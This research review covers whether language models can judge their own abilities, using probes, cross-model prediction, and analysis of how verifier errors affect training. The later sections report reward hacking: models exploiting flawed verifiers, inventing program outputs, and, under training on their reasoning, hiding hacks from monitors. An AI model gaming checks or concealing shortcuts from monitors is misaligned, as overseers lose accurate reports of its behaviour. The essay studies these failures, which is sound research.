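A solver that can judge an answer only after finishing it can't save the effort of producing it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a problem and choose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To find out what each model could do, they had it attempt every problem five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were, because a guess is more likely to be right on multiple choice.

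They then compared two ways of teaching the decision. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct label, "solve" or "delegate". In reinforcement learning with GRPO, it writes its own reasoning and a decision, and receives a reward of +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if not.

The difficulty with this set-up is that training changes the model whose ability the labels describe. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on bare labels for mathematics cut its performance to 13.3 per cent of the original level. In science, the model agreed more closely with the old labels as its ability declined. It was learning to describe the solver it had been before training. To avoid missing this, Yang and colleagues measured each trained model's ability again instead of testing the model against the original labels.

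Reinforcement learning avoided the problem by leaving the model's ability almost unchanged. Across six models, average performance after training was 100.8 per cent of its original level in mathematics and 102.0 per cent in science. Across eight settings, an average of 4.5 per cent of individual problems changed between solvable and unsolvable, less than the 5.4 per cent expected from chance variation between two rounds of attempts. Qwen3-4B's decisions about whether to solve or delegate mathematics problems improved from 0.51 to 0.80 on macro F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the two choices equal weight.

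Gentler forms of fine-tuning also preserved the models' abilities but led to worse decisions about which problems to attempt. In one version, Qwen3-4B learnt from explanations written by a stronger model. It then chose to solve 82.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8 per cent it could solve, so it had learnt how often it succeeds. But it hadn't learnt which problems it could solve, and only 79.0 per cent of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted everything. With reinforcement learning, 87.8 per cent were right.

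The skill carried over to new material. On 722 Python problems, two models trained only on mathematics or science made much better decisions about which to attempt than before training, when they had attempted every problem. To test whether the models had only learnt which problems are hard for any model, Yang and colleagues compared the decisions with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions still correlated with the solver's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the solver's rate instead, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. This suggests that the solvers had learnt something specific to themselves, though the correlations are modest. A closely related model would have made a harder comparison, since models from one family probably find the same problems difficult.

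The labels in this method are fixed, so it works only while the solver's ability stays the same. Most training on verdicts is meant to improve the solver, so the labels would need regular replacement. The calibration reward of Damani and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares each statement of confidence with the answer the model has just given. They suggest that having to keep up with a changing ability may be one reason the calibration carried over to other questions.

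### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

If a model's stated confidence can omit information it has internally, researchers need to look inside the model. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for two signals that matter in reinforcement learning. One is the value of a situation, here the probability that the model will reach a right answer from its current state. The other is the prediction error, the change in that probability from one step to the next. They called the parts of the model that encode value "value neurons" and the parts that encode prediction error "dopamine neurons", because dopamine neurons encode such errors in animals. They present the names only as an analogy.

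At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, and a "neuron" here is one position in that list. The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer would be right. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to the probe. The probe's AUROC barely fell, even when fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons remained. Those remaining neurons are the value neurons.

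To find the dopamine neurons, the researchers estimated the model's chance of success after each paragraph of a solution by having it finish from that point several times. If a paragraph raised the chance from 30 to 80 per cent, the prediction error was +0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found the key step of a problem, and in another it dipped when the model made a mistake. The average relation was much weaker than these examples suggest, with a rank correlation of 0.28 across the layers of one model, even though the researchers had left out all the small changes. Still, using this probe to choose among four possible next steps gave an average accuracy of 72.3 per cent on mathematics problems, compared with 66.1 per cent for choosing at random.

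Xu and colleagues also set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero, in a 7-billion-parameter model that had solved 75.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Disabling the value neurons changed recall of facts only a little, lowering it by 3.0 points on one test and raising it by 3.6 on another.

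The model evidently needs these neurons for reasoning, but it may not use them to judge its chances of success. The same positions may carry other information that the reasoning depends on. Damage is also more likely to spoil a long solution than a one-line fact, which could explain the difference between the tasks. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with positions whose activity is unusually large. A more direct test would be to raise or lower the value signal slightly and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to check its work, give up or express doubt.

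Before the answer began, a probe on the value neurons predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. So the models represented more about their chances than their stated confidence reflected. Much of this may be information about the question, however, since question length alone gave an AUROC of 0.62 and beat the probe on both sets for one model. The reported probe results also use whichever level of pruning worked best, which favours the probe somewhat.

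Reward training does not appear to have created the value neurons. Xu and colleagues compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other teams had trained from it using verdicts. Of the top 1 per cent of value neurons in the base model, roughly 44 per cent were also in the top 1 per cent of each trained model, whereas chance would give about 1 per cent. The two trained models shared about 38 per cent with each other. If training on verdicts had created these neurons, the trained models would probably resemble each other more than they resemble the base model. The comparison covers only the neurons' locations, so reward training may still have made their signal more accurate or changed how the model uses it.

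## Is the solver learning about itself or about the tasks?

The probe on value neurons predicted a model's success before the model had written anything, but question length alone predicted it nearly as well. Much of a model's apparent self-knowledge may therefore be knowledge of which questions are hard.

A second model can help separate what the solver learns about itself from what it learns about the tasks. Suppose the solver from the phone-number example has attempted 200 programming tasks, and another model receives the full record of which ones the solver passed. Both then forecast the solver's results on new tasks. If the solver forecasts better, it has privileged access, meaning that it can predict itself better than another model with the same evidence can. If the other model does just as well, the solver has no such access. Its forecasts may still be accurate, and it can use them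 to decline a task or check an answer.

A further test is to withhold the record from the second model. If its forecasts stay as good as the solver's, the solver has only learnt which tasks are hard. If they get worse, the record contained information specific to this solver, which anyone who read it could have learnt. So a solver may learn a lot about itself from feedback without privileged access to that information.

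### Two large models predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and a judge with access to the correct answers marked their answers. The researchers then trained each model on about 10,000 of its own results and, separately, on the other's. The trained models predicted whether an answer to a new question would be right, either from the question and answer together or from the question alone.

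| Predictor | Model being predicted | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When Llama's answers were visible, Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did, by 8.7 points. But Qwen also knew more of the material, scoring 83.5 per cent on MMLU to Llama's 78.3, so it could often see that Llama's answer was wrong. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that it understands Llama's limits better. When the answers were hidden, the predictor had to judge whether Llama could answer a question without having an answer to grade, and Qwen's lead shrank to 0.6 points.

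Xiao and colleagues mostly compare accuracy, which was 77.6 per cent when Llama predicted its own success from the question alone and 78.2 per cent when Qwen predicted Llama's. These figures are weak evidence because Llama gets about 78 per cent of the questions right, so always predicting success would have done equally well. AUROC is more informative, and by that measure Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did, with a larger lead when it predicted itself.

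Comparing the average of the two self-predictions with the average of the two cross-predictions can separate self-access from general strength. Each model is the predictor once and the target once in each pair, so differences in strength cancel out. When the answers were hidden, the self-predictions were about one point better on average, which could be chance with some 3,500 test questions. When the answers were visible, the self-predictions were nearly two points worse, possibly because the mistaken belief that led a model to a wrong answer also makes that answer look right to it.

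### What other models' failures add

If the predictable part of success is mostly shared between models, other models' failures should help a solver judge itself. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own, and compared it with eight copies each trained on one model's record. The joint predictor was more accurate for all eight models, averaging 82.9 per cent against 80.7, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's success better than the copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record, scoring 0.867 against 0.835.

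Each single-record copy was trained on only about an eighth as many examples, so part of the difference may come from the amount of training. The predictors were also given the answers, and learning to grade one model's answers should help with grading another's. But even when the predictors were given only the questions, the joint predictor was still about two percentage points more accurate, presumably because the models find some of the same questions difficult.

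A smaller part concerned the individual model. In a version where the predictor was given the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9 to 76.3 per cent and AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The joint predictor had learnt something about each model's strengths from outside the model.

A predictor can also learn some of this from its context. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five past results of Gemma3-27B that most resembled each new case, and its AUROC in predicting Gemma rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve with the same examples. In the contract experiment, models learnt very little from their own results about which tasks they would fail, but those results came from whatever tasks they had already been given, whereas Xiao and colleagues searched for relevant ones.

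### Success predicted before the first word

All these forecasts came from a model's output, either the probability it gave to the word "yes" or a percentage it wrote. A model's activations can contain information that its output leaves out. Several teams have trained probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics contest. Each problem has a difficulty rating based on how students did, which allows a comparison between what is hard for people and what is hard for the model. Probes predicted both from the same activations, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Human difficulty was therefore easier to read from the activations. Still, the probe predicted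 the model's failures better than the human ratings did, so it had picked up more than human difficulty.

This signal became harder to detect when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent between low and high reasoning effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible, non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that some of the information was there in a more complicated form. On the contest problems, however, the non-linear probe could barely predict the model's success rate at high effort. This may be partly because long reasoning makes the result depend more on what happens after the model has read the question.

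Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler probe on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over the trivia questions it went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The further a new question's activations lie in the direction $w$, the more likely the model is to answer it correctly. As few as 160 questions were enough to find a useful direction.

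For comparison, the team trained classifiers to predict success from text embeddings of the questions. These did slightly better than the probe on new trivia questions, but the probe did better on other subjects. It beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in, and by 10 to 22 on questions about the birth years of notable people. No method worked well on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

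The correctness of code also seems to be predictable. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states to predict whether its first program would pass for each of 444 competitive programming tasks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.842.

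The test for privileged access requires a second model, and none of these experiments included one. Lugoloobi and colleagues showed that the signal differs from difficulty for humans, but the same problems may be hard for other models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues concluded that their probe had found information about the model's own abilities that is absent from the wording of the question. But their baseline was a text embedding, which is a weak comparison because another large language model would also have some information about which cities are obscure. Di Cicco's tasks range from easy to hard, which a second model could probably also detect.

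### Predicting one model from inside another

*Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) studies how to choose the cheapest model that can handle each question. Its "scout", a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, reads the question without generating any text. Simple probes on the scout's activations predict whether each of several other models, including the much larger gpt-oss-120b, will succeed. The probes are trained on those models' past results, while the scout stays unchanged.

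The scout's AUROC was 0.83 on a set of programming problems, 0.83 on olympiad mathematics and 0.72 on a harder version of MMLU. A text-embedding model of the same size scored 0.75, 0.73 and 0.64 on the same three sets. So a classifier built on embeddings understates what an outsider can predict, and a solver that beats one has not thereby shown privileged access to itself.

*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a model's own activations and another model's activations predict its success. On about 14,500 questions from exams and programming contests, gpt-oss-120b's own activations predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.804, while Qwen3.5-122B's activations predicted it with 0.862. Qwen's activations also predicted the success of the other four open models in the comparison better than those models' own activations did. Varshney and colleagues link this to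 the structure of Qwen's activations, which spread information over more dimensions and place successes further from failures.

As before, averaging over predictors and targets removes such differences in general quality. The table shows the results for Varshney and colleagues' six open models and Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

| Models compared | AUROC, predicting themselves | AUROC, predicting each other |
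|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, question only | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 |
| Five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with no training as predictors | 0.685 | 0.694 |
| Six open models, from activations | 0.835 | 0.838 |

Self-access makes little difference in any of the four. Without training, Qwen3-8B even predicted each of the other four small models better than it predicted itself.

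### Questions on which models disagree

Averaging over all questions could hide a real advantage in predicting a model's success from its own activations rather than another model's. If two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, anything in one model's activations that predicts its own success will also predict the other's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems. They trained probes on the activations of three models to predict each model's success. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations predicted its success little or no better than another model's did.

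The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that just one model of a pair had answered correctly. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave predictions that were about 5 per cent better, and they did so in all nine combinations of model and question set. In mathematics they still gave no advantage. This difference makes sense if the factual signal reflects whether a model remembers a particular fact, which depends on its own training. The factual advantage also grew gradually from the early-to-middle layers onwards, as one would expect if the model were retrieving facts from memory.

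The team's choice of questions probably exaggerates the advantage. Each question was one that one model got right and the other got wrong, so if a probe on Gemma's activations predicts Llama's success partly by detecting whether Gemma will succeed, that signal makes its predictions worse. This can happen only if the activations hold information specific to each model, so the gap is evidence that such information exists. But it overstates what a model would gain on an ordinary mixture of questions. The mathematics result is more convincing for the same reason, since a model's own activations gave no advantage even on a test that favoured them.

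Another way to control for task difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. It reports that when the answers were to different questions, activations early in an answer predicted its correctness no better than the best outside reader of the same text. When two answers were to the same question, a signal remained that task difficulty cannot explain.

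### How far the two sides agree

The results conflict less than they first appear to. A solver's activations contain information about its chances of solving a task, and some of that information is distinct from how hard people find the task. Another capable model can learn most of the same information from the solver's past results. Direct access to the activations adds a little for factual questions, but no one has yet detected a benefit in mathematics.

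An outside system can use other models' results to help predict how a new model will perform. When Milios and Pal added a model to their system, they needed its results on only ten problems. They averaged the forecasts for the existing models and adjusted that average to fit the new one. On four of five question sets, the system saved 19 to 27 per cent of the cost, compared with 23 to 33 per cent when it had full training data for every model. As the earlier calculation showed, ten verdicts give only a rough success rate, so the information about which tasks are hard came from the other models.

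The scout was evidently better at judging how hard a question was than at predicting which model would get it right. If its forecasts correctly identified which model would succeed, sending each question to the model with the highest predicted chance of success should beat using a single model throughout. On seven of Milios and Pal's nine question sets, this method did slightly worse than always using the most accurate model, by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

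Those differences are specific to one solver, and privileged access would be most useful for learning about them. Yang and colleagues' solvers had learned something about them, since their decisions to hand over a problem followed their own success rates more closely than those of an unrelated model. But that knowledge may not be privileged, because a second model trained on the same labels might have made equally good decisions.

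### Do one model's lessons help another?

The same question applies to lesson memories. A note that an online form needs a date in a certain format should help any model filling it in, while a note that the solver tends to skip boundary cases should help most when the model reading it has the same habit. Swapping memories between models could therefore show whether the notes are about the tasks or the solver.

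In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better on average with memories written by other models than with no memory. This was true both when the stronger GPT-5-mini wrote for Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2 and when the weaker models wrote for GPT-5-mini. But each model did best with its own memories. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) reports the same pattern for memory designs, meaning the rules for what to store and how to retrieve it. On a test of website tasks, designs optimised for one model helped every other model, but each model did best with the design optimised for it.

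Most of the benefit seems to come from knowledge of the tasks, and a smaller part depends on the model. That smaller part need not be self-knowledge, because a note could work better for the model that wrote it without containing any true statement about that model. A model may follow instructions more readily when they are in its own style, or its notes may suit the tools it prefers and the tasks it can nearly solve. *Memory Transfer Learning* suggests that memories contain biases specific to the model that wrote them. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* points to differences in how well models interpret images, follow instructions and use what they retrieve.

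Successful transfer doesn't rule out self-knowledge either, because models share many habits. If most coding models skip boundary cases, one model's accurate description of its own weakness will help the others too.

Changing either the tasks or the model provides a further check. If lessons are mainly about the solver, they should transfer better to new tasks than to a different solver. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tested both changes with agents that had to recognise questions with no answer. The agents' memories transferred much more reliably to another model than to another set of questions. Xiao and colleagues' joint predictor also coped better with new models than with new material. On a different set of questions, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on that set, but its calibration error was 0.105 compared with 0.023.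 Both results are the opposite of what one would expect if lessons were mainly about the solver, but the comparison is rough because two question sets may differ more than two language models do.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) sets out a more controlled way to swap memories. Two models each read the other's store of lessons, which stays the same for every task. One comparison covers only tasks that the reader never solved in four attempts without a memory but the store's writer solved at least once, so the store should contain something the reader lacks. There are 49 such tasks in one direction and only 7 in the other, so the smaller group could reveal only a large effect.

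That design is good at detecting useful knowledge about tasks. To detect knowledge about the solver, an experiment would need two models that fail the same tasks for different reasons, such as one that skips boundary cases and one that misreads output formats. If each model gained more from its own notes than from the other's, even after someone had rewritten all the notes in one style, the notes would probably contain something true about the model that wrote them.

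## Can a solver tell its own errors from the verifier's?

A solver's record of verdicts includes the verifier's mistakes. A test suite may reject a correct program over a trailing space, or accept a wrong one because nobody wrote a test for the boundary case. A solver that takes every verdict as true will misjudge its own accuracy. To correct for this, it needs to know how often the verifier errs, which it can't work out from the verdicts alone.

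### One equation, three unknowns

Let *p* be the share of the solver's answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The acceptance rate is then

$$a = ps + (1-p)f.$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 46 per cent of a solver's programs. At least two quite different situations would produce that figure.

| | Better solver, strict verifier | Weaker solver, lenient verifier |
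|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right (*p*) | 50% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (*s*) | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | 2% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate (*a*) | 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46 | 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 |
| Rejected answers that were right | 9% | 0% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 2% | 13% |

The last two rows show why the difference matters to the solver. In the first situation, about one rejection in eleven is wrong, so the solver should sometimes stand by a rejected answer. In the second, every rejection is correct, and the solver should instead doubt the programs that passed, since about one in eight of them is wrong.

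A longer record does not help. Thousands of verdicts would pin down the acceptance rate very precisely, but the success rate also depends on the other two numbers:

$$p = \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

If the solver's only information about the verifier's accuracy is that it accepts at least 90 per cent of right answers and at most 10 per cent of wrong ones, the solver's success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 51 per cent, however many verdicts it has received.

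When the error rates are known, correcting for them is easy and can make a large difference. For the command-line agents that Luo and colleagues studied, the correction lowers the apparent success rate from 55 per cent to just under a third.

### Known answers and extra verifiers

The simplest way to measure a verifier's error rates is to give it programs already known to be right or wrong. If it wrongly rejects one right program in ten, testing 29 right programs gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrongful rejection. A solver can occasionally do something similar when the feedback describes the failed test, but not when it receives only a verdict. Suppose the failed test required the program to reject the phone number 2231567890. If the task description forbids that number's exchange prefix, the verifier was right to reject the program. If the description allows the prefix,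 the test is probably wrong.

Often nobody knows the right answers, but several verifiers can judge the same programs. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates from such judgements in medical records, where several clinicians assess the same patient and may disagree. Their model assigns each item one true answer and each observer their own error rates. It assumes that, given the true answer, observers err independently of each other.

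Three verifiers that each accept or reject a program can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 100 per cent, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the solver's success rate and two error rates for each verifier.

| Solvers | Verifiers judging every answer | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
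| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The last row works if the two solvers have different success rates and each verifier treats both solvers' answers alike.

Having as many frequencies as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" on every answer would produce the same seven frequencies, so we must also assume that the verifiers do better than chance. Each verifier's verdicts must also carry some information about whether an answer is right, and the solver must get some answers right and some wrong.

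Dawid and Skene find the solution by alternating between two steps. They start with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict, and use it to estimate each observer's error rates. They then use those rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to more reliable observers, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method relies on the verifiers agreeing more often than chance. For verifiers 1 and 2, the covariance of their verdicts, which measures that extra agreement, is

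$$p(1-p)(s_1-f_1)(s_2-f_2).$$

If verifiers err independently, any agreement between them beyond chance must come from whether the program is actually right. But verifiers often share mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of a solver's programs are right, another 10 per cent fail only on a boundary case, and three test suites all miss that case because their writers worked from the same incomplete specification. If the suites treat those faulty programs like right ones, the method will report a success rate of 50 per cent and fit the data perfectly. A fourth suite with the same gap would not expose the mistake. This is a serious problem when the verifiers are language models, which tend to find the same questions hard.

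### How an overconfident solver could blame the verifier

Without known answers or independent verifiers, a solver has only its existing self-assessment to help it interpret rejections. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated how often it would succeed.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, analysed mathematically how such a belief distorts what an agent learns. Their agent overestimates its ability and is certain of its estimate. Its results also depend on an outside condition, such as the quality of its colleagues, and it must choose an action to suit that condition. When results are disappointing, it therefore concludes that the condition is worse than it is. It then changes its action to suit this mistaken view, which makes its results worse and its view of the condition more pessimistic.

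A simple case shows how far this can go. Let the result be

$$A + C - k\,|x - C|,$$

where *A* is ability, *C* is the outside condition, *x* is the action and *k*, between 0 and 1, is the cost of choosing an action that doesn't match the condition. The agent overrates its ability by *d* and sets its action equal to its estimate of the condition, Ĉ. It therefore expects a result of *A* + *d* + Ĉ, but gets *A* + *C* − *k*(*C* − Ĉ). Its estimate stops moving when the two are equal, which happens at

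$$C - \hat{C} = \frac{d}{1-k}.$$

If the agent overrates its ability by 10 points and *k* is one half, its estimate of the condition ends up 20 points too low. If it starts with the ideal action and updates its estimate after each result, the error is 6.7 points after the first round, 11.1 after the second and 14.1 after the third. An agent that underrates its ability by 10 points ends up overestimating the condition by only 6.7 points, because the bad results of its mistaken action pull its estimate back down.

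For a solver, the verifier is one such outside condition. Suppose a solver believes 80 per cent of its programs are right, but only 50 per cent are, and the verifier is perfect. The solver will conclude that the verifier rejects three in eight of its good programs. If it then spends more effort on layout and wording, to satisfy a verifier it thinks is too strict, and less on checking the logic, its success rate might fall to 40 per cent. If it still believes 80 per cent of its programs are right, it will conclude that the verifier now rejects half of the good ones.

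It is an open question whether language models do this. The agent in the theory never doubts its ability, whereas some models in the contract experiment became less confident after failing. But those models were told that a failed contract meant they had been overconfident, which discouraged them from blaming the tests. A fairer trial would not tell models why their work was rejected, and would include some rejections that were the verifier's fault.

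### Verifier errors that slow, cap or ruin training

When a solver is trained on verdicts, the trainer's program treats every verdict as correct and doesn't consider whether the solver or the verifier made the error. Each verifier mistake therefore shifts the solver's weights in some direction, and the overall effect depends on whether those shifts cancel out.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect verifier exists. They added one kind of mistake at a time to its verdicts and trained two models on them with a variant of GRPO. Each of the 500 training steps used four answers to each of 64 sums. The table gives the models' accuracy on 500 new sums.

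| Mistake added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Slowed |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Slowed |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Slowed |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Capped |
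| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Capped |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Ruined |

The random mistakes did surprisingly little harm, though OLMo was more than 13 points behind when its verifier rejected half of its right answers. The capped runs did worse than their gains over the starting scores suggest. Qwen already solved 53.3 per cent of the sums before any training when the researchers made its choice of words less random, so its 64.3 per cent after training with the "Certainly" flaw is a small improvement.

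### Why a solver can learn a consistent flaw

When a verifier errs at random, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns an average reward of

$$f + (s-f)p.$$

If the verifier's errors are random, the solver can raise its average reward only by being right more often, because no style of answer attracts more mistaken acceptances than any other. Random mistakes sometimes reward wrong answers, but they reward different sorts of wrong answers, so their effects on training mostly cancel over thousands of groups. Egashira and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues, who found that training can still succeed perfectly if *s* is greater than *f*, but collapses if *s* is smaller. The strict and lenient verifiers in the first example would therefore both be good enough to train on if their errors were random, since *s* − *f* is 0.88 for one and 0.90 for the other.

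A verifier with a consistent flaw rewards the same feature every time. Suppose a solver writes four wrong answers to a sum, one of which contains the word "python". The flawed verifier gives that answer a reward of 1 and the others 0, so its advantage is 1.73 and theirs are −0.58. The same happens on later sums where the word appears, and the updates add up. Once every answer contains the word, every answer earns the same reward and the group has no further effect on training. With the verifier that accepted near misses, OLMo and Qwen reached this point about a tenth of the way through training. After that, almost all their answers passed, so further training did little to make them exact.

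The words "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the sum properly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a small program and then made up the program's output. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

To test this explanation, the researchers measured how well each rewarded phrase went with correct answers before training. They took the model's answers that contained the phrase and averaged the advantages a perfect verifier would have given them:

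$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing phrase *t* and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of answer *y* under the perfect verifier. They then trained OLMo on about 60 different three-word phrases, one at a time. Common phrases that went with wrong answers ruined training. Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and its success rate fell to 2 per cent. Phrases that went with right answers, such as "to the result", capped it at around 70 per cent. Rarer phrases that went with wrong answers, such as "let me verify", tended to die out before they did any harm.

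What a solver learns from a flawed verifier depends partly on the solver's existing habits. The "python" flaw had no effect on a version of Qwen2.5 that never wrote the word. Someone who knew only the verifier's flaw could not have predicted which of the two Qwen models it would ruin.

The verifier's overall error rate is also a poor guide to the results of training. Halving the range of accepted near misses, so that the verifier accepted errors in only one direction, reduced mistaken acceptances at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Mistaken rejections were much less harmful than mistaken acceptances, even in large numbers. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learnt to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learnt to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both had learnt something about the verifier, but they then learnt the arithmetic too,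 because only right answers were rewarded.

An intermittent flaw falls between the two cases. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80 per cent of the time, training was very slow but did not fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the models did not exploit the flaw at all. Perhaps they learnt to get most sums right before the habit could spread, and from then on solving the sum earned more reward than answering "python".

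Known answers also help in training, though the models may keep the habit that the flawed verifier rewards. Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten rescued most of the capped runs, but preventing the collapse with "python" required it at every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded feature and learnt to combine it with correct working. The flawed verifier then accepted everything and had no further influence, so the models learnt their arithmetic from the perfect verifier.

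These were artificial flaws in a simple task, and real verifiers may have several flaws that interact. The pattern did hold for a model with 32 billion parameters.

### When written reasoning affects the reward

A verifier can also correctly assess the wrong thing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the reward depended partly on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

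During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of hacks it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. An observer who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

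In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, which could have come from flaws in the tasks.

If mentioning a hack regularly lowered the model's reward, that was a consistent flaw in Egashira and colleagues' sense. The model then learnt which words to avoid. It need not have learnt that shortcuts were wrong, or even that it took them. The training also made the model's reasoning less useful as evidence of whether it recognised its own shortcuts, since not mentioning them there would mean very little.

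In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it normally avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Such training can also happen by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function and also affected two other models.

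Current models differ widely in how often they exploit a check. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and above 10 per cent for several other companies' models.

### Changing the verifier

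An experimenter can separate the solver's errors from the verifier's by replacing the verifier and keeping the solver unchanged. In the first example, both solvers had 46 per cent of their programs accepted. Under a perfect verifier, acceptance would rise to 50 per cent for one and fall to 40 per cent for the other. Telling these two rates apart would take about 265 attempts, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way.

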